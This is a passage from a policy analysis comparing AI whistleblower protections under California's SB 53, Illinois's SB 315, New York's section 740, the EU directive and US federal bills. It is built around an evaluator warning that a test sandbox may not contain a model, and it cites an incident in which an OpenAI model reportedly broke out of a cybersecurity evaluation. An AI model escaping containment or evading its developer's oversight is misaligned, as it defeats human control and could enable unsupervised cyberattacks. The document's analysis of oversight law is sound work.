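| EU: Whistleblower Directive | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors and their staff, job applicants, shareholders; relatives are also protected | Violations of the AI Act, including likely future ones | Reasonable grounds |
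| US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced 15 May 2025; not passed | Employees and independent contractors, current or former | Violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone obtain the technology | Reasonable belief |
| US: Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 June 2026 | People working for AI companies | Violations of federal law | Reasonable belief |

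Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The bill's whistleblower section copies California's wording almost exactly. In California, that wording sets the limit on protection for reporting dangers that break no law, but Illinois employees can also rely on their state's broader general whistleblower act. SB 315 amends that act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the bill in good faith, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegality and name New York as the one exception, but Illinois is another.

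Grassley introduced the federal bill with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). A year later, Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), still listed the bill's introduction as the latest action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. When Sayidali and colleagues wrote about the amendment in August, it was still awaiting a vote, and they thought it gave the proposal its best chance of getting one.

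### Former staff, contractors, evaluators and relatives

The case for covering former employees is that they often know as much about recent events as their former colleagues, and that a company can still hurt them after they leave, as OpenAI's exit agreements showed. SB 53 mentions only employees. The official text in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* includes former employees and forbids actions that would damage their current or future employment. Grassley's bill covers former employees and former contractors, and prohibits blacklisting by employers.

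Contractors are a harder case for a drafter because they range from individuals who work full-time at one company for years to firms with many clients. LawAI notes that frontier developers frequently use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects them, though LawAI thinks a long-term, full-time contractor could argue in court that they are legally an employee.

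Illinois counts people who work on a contractual basis as employees unless the company shows that they work free of its control, that their work falls outside its usual business or is done away from its premises, and that they have an independently established trade or business. New York protects independent contractors directly if they are individuals with no employees of their own.

That still leaves out many third-party evaluators. Suppose a developer hires a testing firm, one of the firm's employees warns the authorities about the developer's model, and the developer drops the firm in response. The employee would struggle to show that New York's section 740 applied, because it protects reports about the practices of the reporter's own employer, which here is the testing firm. The EU's directive handles this better, because it covers people who work for a company's contractors and subcontractors.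 The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects individuals from retaliation by anyone who pays them for their work, but it does not clearly protect a testing firm that loses a contract, and it does not cover an unpaid researcher with an ordinary account.

LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out relatives, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. An employee of one developer may keep quiet because a husband or wife works there too, or at a company that does business with it. New York and Illinois protect family members in one respect, by forbidding employers from threatening to report their immigration status. The EU's directive goes further and protects relatives who could suffer retaliation in their own jobs. Protecting relatives in this way would not entitle more people to make reports, so the usual worry about false alarms hardly applies.

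Protection also depends on the employer, because only staff of frontier developers can use the special protections in SB 53 and SB 315. Whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power it has used, which companies do not always publish. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the threshold. An employee elsewhere might need to know a confidential computing figure to tell whether the law applies. Grassley's bill avoids this problem by setting no computing or revenue threshold.

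### A warning that a model may escape

In the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who foresaw this and told a government body. To compare the laws, suppose that the employee works on a large frontier developer's evaluation team and has sound technical reasons to think the test environment is weak, but that no harm has occurred yet.

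In California, the employee probably qualifies as a covered employee. The type of danger also qualifies, because the model would be evading its developer's control and might carry out a cyberattack unsupervised. But the harm may not be large enough, since breaking into one software company would probably not cause 50 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. A model able to disable hospitals or a power grid might, and an evaluator who has watched the model find unknown vulnerabilities could reasonably argue that nobody can predict how far it would go. However, the employee may have to make this argument in court after losing the job.

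Section 1102.5 offers a more reliable route if the company's safety framework is specific. The framework must address the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. If it promises an isolated test environment and the company has not built one, any employee may report the breach. An employee has much less to report if the framework promises only suitable precautions.

In New York the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, not a risk of mass casualties, but must usually give a supervisor a chance to fix the problem first. Naming the model, the weakness and the systems within reach should make the danger specific. It is less certain that the weakness endangers public safety if the likely damage is to a software company's data. The same question arises under Illinois's general act, but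 that act requires only a good-faith belief. SB 315 won't help much with breaches of a company's framework in 2027, because Illinois does not require companies to have one until January 2028.

In the EU, the employee would have to connect the warning to the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so running dangerous tests in a weak environment may violate that duty. The directive covers violations that have already happened and those that are very likely to happen. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a model the company has not yet put on the European market. The directive also works through the national laws of member states, so it is more useful to an employee in Paris than to one in San Francisco.

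Grassley's bill includes dangers to national security, so a likely cyberattack would fit more easily than under the state laws. But the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger alone, a gap its supporters rarely mention. An employee who tells an agency about the weakness a day after finding it may not be protected, because the company may not have had time to respond badly. The separate ground for security lapses does not clearly solve this, because it concerns failures that could let someone obtain the technology. A weak test environment fits only if someone else could obtain the model or its weights through it. Congress could close the gap by protecting reports of the danger itself.

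The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would protect the warning only if the employee reasonably believed that the company was violating federal law. Bullock calls the lack of effective whistleblower protections a serious defect, and notes that state laws already protect most reports of this kind. Trahan's office has indicated that it may be willing to fix this in a later version. The draft's definitions are broader than California's in some respects. It has no single-incident rule, and it counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. If Congress passed the draft, an employee would be protected for reporting that a company had illegally concealed a model's escape, but would still lack protection for warning that a lawful test might lead to one.

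Legislators could also protect this employee by making weak containment illegal. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, after the Hugging Face incident. If such language created a binding duty, the employee's warning would become a report of a suspected violation, and section 1102.5 would protect it without any change to whistleblower law. This approach works well for dangers legislators have already thought of, but an employee may be the first to notice a new one.

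The answers change if the person giving the warning is a contractor, or if the employee fears an incident that would kill 49 people.

| Law or proposal | A contractor gives the same warning | An employee warns of 49 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | Only if the company may also be breaking the law |
| Illinois | Yes under the general act, unless the contractor is genuinely independent | Yes, under the general act |
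| New York | Yes, for an individual who employs nobody | Yes |
| EU | Yes, if the warning concerns a violation of the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the company has failed to respond appropriately | Yes, on the same condition |
| Great American AI Act | At most for a violation of federal law | Only for a violation of federal law |

The figure of 49 deaths is LawAI's example of how strange a fixed threshold looks when an employee has to apply it. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and contrasts it with New York's law, which can cover significant harm to a single person. In practice, the threshold is slightly less harsh than it appears. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident that killed 49 people and seriously injured two others would meet it. Few employees can predict an exact toll, and someone who thinks 49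 deaths is the most likely outcome will usually have reason to think more than 50 are possible. The act requires only a foreseeable and material risk of that. The threshold probably does more damage by discouraging people who are unsure whether they meet it than by excluding those who clearly don't.

### Weighing narrow scope against broad scope

The best argument for limiting protection to safety staff is that their reports should be better informed. LawAI criticizes the limit but accepts that people responsible for critical safety incidents are probably best placed to assess the risks. An office with few technical experts can investigate only so many claims, and it may miss an important report if it receives hundreds from people who each misunderstood one alarming output. Another concern, raised by Gandhi, is that some employees would use the protection against the company in ordinary disputes.

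But a job title is a poor way to identify well-informed people. In the escape example, the weakness might be in the network around the model, where an infrastructure engineer who has never run a safety evaluation is most likely to notice it. A contractor hired to attack the model could learn more about its abilities in a month than most permanent staff. The Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. SB 53's second tier leaves all of them out, even when they have the best evidence.

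The belief standard is a better filter than a restriction by job because it excludes claims with no reasonable basis, whoever makes them, while a job restriction excludes good and bad claims alike. A reasonable belief can still be wrong, and an office has to read a report before it can judge it, but California already accepts these drawbacks for suspected violations of law, which any employee in any industry may report. The late amendments therefore did little to reduce the number of people who could make a protected complaint about a frontier developer. They mainly denied most of those people protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no law.

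Concern about trade secrets does not justify restricting protection by job either. Safety staff often have access to the company's most sensitive information, so protecting only them does little to keep secrets inside. Limiting who may receive a report, as SB 53 already does, addresses the problem more directly.

Supporters of a narrow rule have a stronger case on subject matter. AI products can contribute to many kinds of harm, from bad medical advice to dangerous driving, and a standard of "substantial and specific danger" could apply to a large share of them. An office created to deal with catastrophes would then receive complaints that belong with a consumer or medical regulator, whereas a high threshold would make the office's purpose clear.

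Employees have to apply the threshold before anyone has investigated. They may know that a safeguard fails without knowing how many people would die, and finding out may require information they aren't allowed to see. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. The phrase also excludes vague unease, since the danger has to be serious and identifiable. An agency can pass a complaint about medical advice to the right regulator far more easily than it can discover a danger that employees were afraid to report.

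A better starting point is to protect employees, former employees and contractors, including the staff of contracted evaluators, when they reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger. This should include dangers to national security as well as public health and safety, so that the law covers warnings about cyberattacks. A legislature that wants a special office for catastrophes can set a high threshold for the cases that office must investigate, without requiring whistleblowers to meet that threshold to keep their jobs. New York's section 740 already comes close to this approach without defining AI.

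### What federal preemption would do

SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could matter at companies that do military work.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to stop the states from each regulating AI in their own way. According to the Public Press, the order directs the Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatens to withhold high-speed internet funding from states that do not comply. State laws stay in force under such an order unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

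For three years, the Great American AI Act would preempt any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, but not laws that apply generally. Development includes training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Some commentators think this would remove only the Californian, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers, but Bullock expects courts would probably read it more broadly. He supports the draft's federal safety rules but opposes passing it in its current form because he thinks it would preempt too much.

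The general whistleblower laws should survive. Section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and Illinois's Whistleblower Act apply to employers in every industry, so they do not specifically regulate AI development. New Yorkers would keep almost all the protection they have now. Employees in Illinois would lose SB 315's whistleblower section but could still report substantial and specific dangers under the Whistleblower Act.

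Californian employees would be in a weaker position. If the draft removed SB 53's duties on safety frameworks and transparency, employees would lose protection for reporting violations of them. But the draft would create similar federal duties, and section 1102.5 already protects reports of violations of federal law, so employees would still have much of this protection. They might lose the protection for reporting dangers that break no law. A developer could argue that this part of SB 53 specifically regulates AI development, since it applies only to frontier developers and concerns risks from their models. An employee could answer that it regulates how companies treat their staff and doesn't affect how they train models. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so a court would have no direct precedent to follow.

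If the developer won, an evaluator in San Francisco who warned the state that a model might escape from a lawful test would have no clear protection under state or federal law, though the same evaluator in New York could still rely on section 740. Congress could give the San Francisco evaluator clear protection by exempting state whistleblower laws from preemption, or by adding to the draft Grassley's protection for reports of danger.

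## Choosing where reports go and who must act on them

The evaluator in San Francisco who thinks a test environment is too weak to contain a model also has to decide whom to tell. A manager could fix the problem quickly, but may be the person who approved the test. The state Attorney General has no stake in the product launch, but may have no staff who can judge whether the evaluator is right.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but it does not list journalists as recipients.

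### Reporting inside the company

Telling a manager is the simplest and least regulated route. SB 53 forbids retaliation for doing so, but does not require the manager to investigate, reply or pass the warning on.

Large frontier developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Covered employees may use it if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or violating SB 53. Under the text published by the California Legislature, the company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses of wrongdoing.

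LawAI considers these quarterly reports the channel's most important feature, because the board learns from them what worries employees and can check how the company handles those concerns. But a board might not hear of a weak test environment until three months after the test. The act also does not require directors to respond to what they read, although a director who has received a written warning will find it hard to claim ignorance later.

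Illinois will require the same channel from January 2027. Its statute and California's describe the monthly updates and quarterly reports in almost identical words, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois channel as going beyond California's.

Neither statute defines "reasonable". LawAI points out that a company could have the channel run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive whom a report might accuse. It also expects that companies will often be able to identify who sent an anonymous report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies to try. An evaluator would be easy to identify if only four people were familiar with the test environment.

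### What companies promise

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its policy on internal reports, in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised a conflict of interest in its reporting channels, which ran through the legal team that would defend the company against a complaint. The revised version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), puts a compliance team in charge. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company, and includes an anonymous line through which investigators can ask follow-up questions. It also states that staff may report to an outside authority at any time without informing OpenAI.

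OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and "AI safety concerns" differently. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for safety concerns, such as gaps in red-teaming or weak safeguards. The compliance team consults experts about these concerns and may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or may refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. The team tells an anonymous reporter when the review is over, but under the policy this review is not a formal investigation. A safety report is handled as misconduct if it alleges that someone broke the law or deliberately violated a safety policy.

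The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI its criticisms. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI found no commitment in the new version to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide both in practice, but its staff cannot tell from the policy.

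Anthropic has published a narrower policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI describes the reporting policy as "explicitly not a 'complete' whistleblowing policy", because Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Outside research partners and evaluation organisations appear to be allowed to use its reporting channel.

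The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), in which the institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, scored eight companies from 0 to 10. The three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, averaged 0.5 or less. The others did better:

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
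| Channels and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The leading companies scored well on letting people report but badly on handling the reports. All eight companies scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, for offering an appeal, and for measuring outcomes. These scores date from November 2025, before OpenAI revised its policy and Anthropic published its own, and rest partly on the companies' own descriptions. Anthropic had no public policy at the time and supplied details in a survey response, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

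A report is also more likely to lead to action if it reaches a senior person who is not responsible for launching products. Few companies document such a role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on whether they had a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail.

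### Whether staff know and trust the channels

The evidence on this is thin. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and concluded that a large share did not know of their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. *AI Companies* gives no percentages, and AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers, may hear disproportionately from people who distrust their employers.

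The interviews are more useful for explaining why people might not use a channel. One person found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers were automatically told who had taken training on internal whistleblowing, so even trying to understand the system could suggest that an employee was considering a report. A company could fix this quickly by ending the notifications.

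Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by surveying staff anonymously and publishing figures on reports, outcomes and retaliation complaints. AIWI found that none of the six companies it examined published such figures. By comparison, 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published some whistleblowing statistics. AIWI is running a further survey, and Coventry University's ethics board has approved its design.

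### The state attorneys general

California's Attorney General already ran a whistleblower hotline for suspected violations of law. SB 53 lets covered employees use it to report catastrophic dangers too. According to LawAI, the Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. SB 53 adds no deadline and no duty to investigate an employee's report or reply to the employee. The Attorney General may send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

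The act also splits related information between two offices. Companies send their incident reports and their summaries of risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Attorney General's office is the only state office that a covered employee can warn about a danger that breaks no law and still be protected by SB 53. Unless the two offices share what they receive, neither can compare the company's account with the employee's. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. It must review companies' reports, but it only "may" review the public's.

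Illinois avoids part of this problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, lets covered employees report to the Attorney General or to the agency that receives companies' incident reports. They may also call the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. Like California, Illinois sets no deadline for responding to employees who report.

The Illinois act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts any employee report "made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20, and Section 30 only explains how the act's duties relate to other laws. A court might well apply the exemption as the legislators intended, but an employee worried about confidentiality should not have to rely on that.

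New York's RAISE Act does not set up a reporting channel for employees, but in September 2026 the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited anyone with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal AI development to use her office's whistleblower portal, where they can remain anonymous. The local news site FingerLakes1 reports in *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) that the appeal did not name a company or investigation. James will be able to sue companies that violate the RAISE Act once it takes effect in January 2027. Her office can already enforce the state's data-security law, and it has wider powers over fraud, hacking and breaches of privacy.

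Section 740 of New York's Labor Law usually requires an employee to give a supervisor a chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. An employee who accepts James's offer of anonymity without doing this may be unprotected if their employer later identifies them. The statute makes exceptions, for example where the danger is imminent and serious or where the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal the evidence. Anyone publicising the portal should explain these conditions next to the link.

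### Federal authorities and the EU AI Office

SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" but doesn't define it. LawAI thinks the term is broad but may not include members of Congress. OpenAI's policy lists Congress among the outside authorities that staff may approach, so an OpenAI employee who calls a senator can cite that policy even if the statute doesn't protect them. The larger problem is that no federal body has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. An employee can go to the SEC if the company misled investors, or to another agency if the danger falls within its field, and the procedure depends on the agency.

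The European Union has the most detailed outside channel. In November 2025 the AI Office opened a tool for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, including contractors and suppliers. According to the European Commission, they can report in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that the Office confirms receipt within seven days and reports the results of its investigation within three months, or six at most. Three dedicated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a disinterested source, and it says it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

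People outside the EU may use the tool too. A Californian employee would get the confidentiality and the deadlines, but not the EU's protection from retaliation.

| Route | Who may use it | What the recipient must do | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Any employee | Nothing specific under SB 53 | None | Nothing |
| Anonymous internal channel (California; Illinois from 2027) | Safety staff of large frontier developers; others if the company allows it | Update the reporter; inform officers and directors | Monthly; quarterly | Nothing |
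| California Attorney General | Any employee for violations; safety staff also for catastrophic dangers | Refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority | None | Possibly a yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| Illinois Attorney General or state agency (from 2027) | Same division as in California under SB 315; all employees for wider dangers under the general act | Nothing specific | None | No figures required |
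| New York Attorney General | Anyone with inside knowledge | Nothing specific under the RAISE Act | None | No figures required by the RAISE Act |
| Federal authority | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency |
| EU AI Office | Anyone with a professional connection to the provider | Acknowledge the report; give feedback | 7 days; 3 to 6 months | No figures on the tool's page |
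| Press | Anyone, with little legal protection in the US | Nothing | None | Whatever the journalist publishes |

### Trade secrets, classified material and hazardous details

The Information reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against legislation that protects whistleblowers because, they argue, it could lead to the disclosure of trade secrets. One answer is to set up a recipient that companies can trust with secrets. LawAI's comments to the California working group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), recommended a dedicated government hotline or office for AI disclosures, partly because secure handling would reduce the risk of leaks to competitors.

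The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only confidential reports of suspected violations of the law to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The EU AI Office is not a US authority, so an engineer in San Francisco who sends it a secret evaluation method probably cannot rely on the immunity. The immunity also does not clearly cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, even if the warning goes to California's Attorney General.

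SB 53 helps with the second problem because its new protection for covered employees, unlike section 1102.5, has no exception for trade secrets. A developer therefore cannot lawfully punish an evaluator for including a trade secret in a protected warning. It is unclear whether the state act would also defeat a federal trade-secret lawsuit. A legislature could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to confidential reports of any danger the whistleblower law covers, though only Congress can do this for federal claims.

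Employees can often report a danger without revealing secrets. For example, reporting that the test network can reach the internet gives a competitor nothing useful. Copying documents is riskier. OpenAI's policy treats taking documents outside its systems as theft "unless protected by law", which leaves the employee to judge what the law protects. If the recipient can demand records from the company, as the AI Office can, the employee only has to say where they are.

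The same approach works for hazardous information. An office can begin an inquiry once it knows that a model gave working instructions for a pathogen, on what date, and in which test. The office does not need the instructions themselves, and a general hotline is a bad place to store them.

Classified information is subject to stricter limits. Passing it to someone without authorisation can be a crime, and neither state whistleblower law nor the EU tool changes that. Someone working on a company's military contract needs a recipient with the right clearance, such as the inspector general of the government department concerned. A state that tells AI workers to call its hotline should warn them about this before they report anything.

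### When going public is protected

SB 53 does not explicitly protect going to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent and every official has ignored it. OpenAI's policy lists "media leaks" of confidential information as misconduct. That is hard to reconcile with the full marks the Future of Life Institute gave the company two months earlier for protecting responsible disclosure to the media.

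The policy's European appendix summarises the more generous rules that apply under EU law. Public disclosure may be protected in three situations:

- The person has already reported the concern, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limits.
- They reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may conceal or destroy the evidence.

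These conditions address most of the concern that employees would publish secrets over ordinary disagreements. An engineer in Paris who dislikes a launch decision does not meet them, but one whose warning about an imminent escape has gone unanswered may. American legislators could adopt similar conditions, but the first works only if the authority must respond by a deadline. California has set no deadline, so an employee there could never show that the Attorney General had missed one.

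### Internal reporting first, or a free choice

Companies have good reasons to want the first chance to respond. OpenAI argues that safety concerns are often best discussed in the normal course of work because judging them takes much context. For example, an evaluator may not know that another team has already isolated the test network, and a colleague can quickly tell them. Internal reports may also improve a company's conduct. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that a higher volume of reports was associated with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. But well-run companies may attract more reports, so the study does not prove that reporting caused these outcomes.

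The case against compulsory internal reporting is that it warns the person who may want to hide the problem and identifies the employee before any outsider knows what they saw. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises people to avoid internal channels generally, especially those run by company lawyers. Internal reporting can also leave someone without legal protection. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, do not protect someone who reports inside the company but not to the SEC.

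More than nine in ten of the retaliation cases brought against companies under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally, according to research that AIWI cites. This is weak evidence about which route is safer, because most people report internally first, as did about three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many people used each route without suffering retaliation.

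AIWI found a similar pattern in its review of AI and technology cases. Most people raised their concerns internally, and they usually went outside the company after that failed. Reviews like this tend to make internal channels look worse than they are, because concerns that a company resolves quietly rarely become known whistleblower cases.

Most people try their employer first, so a legal requirement to do so would mainly affect the minority who have decided against it. These people are the most likely to have a reason, such as a manager who is personally involved, which is a strong argument for leaving employees free to choose. California and the EU both allow employees to go directly to an authority. New York's exceptions to its employer-first requirement cover many of the same cases, but an employee has to judge correctly whether one applies before making the report. Companies that want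 to hear concerns first can provide an internal channel that staff trust.

### When the recipient cannot act

If the evaluator calls the California hotline and the company's safety framework makes no specific promise about test environments, someone in the Attorney General's office has to decide whether a sandbox (an isolated computer system for testing) could fail to contain this model. LawAI urges both that office and the Office of Emergency Services to acquire specialist expertise, because SB 53 does not ensure that either has it. Without that expertise, the Attorney General's office is likely to ask the developer whether the worry is justified, even though the evaluator called the hotline to avoid relying on the developer's view.

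An office that agrees with the evaluator may still be unable to help. LawAI concludes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has violated the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 therefore protects a covered employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law, but the offices that receive the warning may only be able to forward it. Forwarding has some value because the Governor or a federal agency might put pressure on the company, but it is unlikely to stop a test planned for next week.

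Europe's AI Office is better placed to act on reports because it has technical staff and can demand documents and access to models. But its enforcement powers depend on the AI Act, so it may invite reports about anything that endangers health or public trust and still be unable to order a remedy for some of them.

A legislature could improve on California's arrangement without giving a state official the power to halt AI development. It could require the office to acknowledge a report within a week, have a qualified person assess it within a month, and tell the reporter the result. It could also let the office demand a written answer from the developer, with penalties for false statements. The developer could still run the test, but only after its directors had put their reasons in writing.

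### The first official count

California is the only one of the three states whose AI law requires figures on employee reports. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about employee reports. The first one may arrive later in 2027, because the act uses "on or before" that date for a separate review by the Department of Technology but not for this report. The act does not require the Attorney General to publish the report, although a report to a legislature may well become public.

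The figures will be incomplete. They include only reports that covered employees make under SB 53's own whistleblower chapter. If an infrastructure engineer outside the safety team uses section 1102.5 to report that the company has broken its framework, the Attorney General need not count the report. The figures also exclude reports to federal authorities and internal channels. A report counts only once the Attorney General has reviewed it, and the act sets no deadline for review, so 20 unread warnings could appear as zero.

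The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a developer's trade secrets. With so few frontier developers in the state, even a short description of a complaint might identify the company and then the person. That risk is a good reason to withhold details but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. The Attorney General could voluntarily publish how many reports arrived from all AI employees, how many the office reviewed, how long the reviews took, and how many reports led to a referral or an inquiry. Illinois will not require even California's limited count, because its yearly report must cover critical safety incidents but need not mention employees' reports.

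## Making protection against retaliation work

An evaluator can report a genuine danger to the right office and still be fired a week later. Whistleblower law seldom prevents this, but it gives the employee a claim against the company afterwards. The value of that claim depends on who has to prove what, how quickly a judge can step in, and how much of the loss the employee can recover.

### Proving why the company acted

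An employee who claims retaliation can usually show that they made a protected report and that the company then dismissed or otherwise harmed them. It is harder to prove that the company did so because of the report. Companies rarely put in writing that they fired someone for reporting to the Attorney General, and they control most of the emails, performance reviews and witnesses that might reveal their reasons.

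Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a covered employee who sues must first show that the report was probably a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. It loses if it can show only that it probably would have done so. According to LawAI, California's general law shifts the burden in the same way for any employee who reports a violation of SB 53.

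Grassley's bill has the same effect because it adopts the burdens of proof from a federal statute that protects airline workers. Employees have to prove less under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds for its action.

California has a limited version of this presumption. Under an earlier law, SB 497, a court presumes retaliation if the employer acts against a worker within 90 days of the protected activity, though the employer can rebut this. An employer can also avoid the presumption by waiting until the 90 days have passed. SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not include the presumption, so a safety employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not benefit from it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI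 Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend that Congress add the same 90-day rule to Grassley's bill.

Illinois's SB 315 prohibits retaliation but has no rule on the burden of proof, and nobody can sue under it. An employee punished for reporting a violation of SB 315 can still sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amended to cover such reports. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that there is "no private right of action", which readers could mistake for a bar on these suits.

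The Illinois act gives the employer a defence if it acted "solely" on grounds other than the report. Suppose a developer fires an engineer partly for a warning and partly for missed deadlines. In California the company can win by proving that it would have fired the engineer for the missed deadlines alone, but in Illinois that defence fails if the warning played any part. However, the Illinois act does not state that showing a "contributing factor" is enough to shift the burden of proof, so the engineer's lawyer has less to rely on at the start of the case.

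### The dismissal at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who was its vice president of product policy. TechSpot, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that she had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which Sam Altman announced in October 2025. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that the dismissal followed a leave of absence.

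OpenAI says it dismissed Beiermeister for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for any concerns she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern of silencing at AI companies, but acknowledge that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

Both accounts fit the public facts. An executive objected to a product, a colleague accused her of discrimination, and she lost her job. OpenAI may have dismissed her to get rid of a critic, because it believed the accusation, or because it believed the accusation and was also less inclined to give a critic the benefit of the doubt. Only internal evidence could distinguish between these explanations, such as whether the colleague complained before or after the executive objected, whether the people who dismissed her knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives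 facing similar accusations.

If a court heard such a case under the California rule, the third explanation would shift the burden to OpenAI, because the objection would have been a contributing factor. OpenAI would then have to show clearly that it would have dismissed her for the accusation alone. It would have a serious argument, because employers have a legal duty to act on discrimination complaints, and a rule that made critics impossible to dismiss would harm their colleagues.

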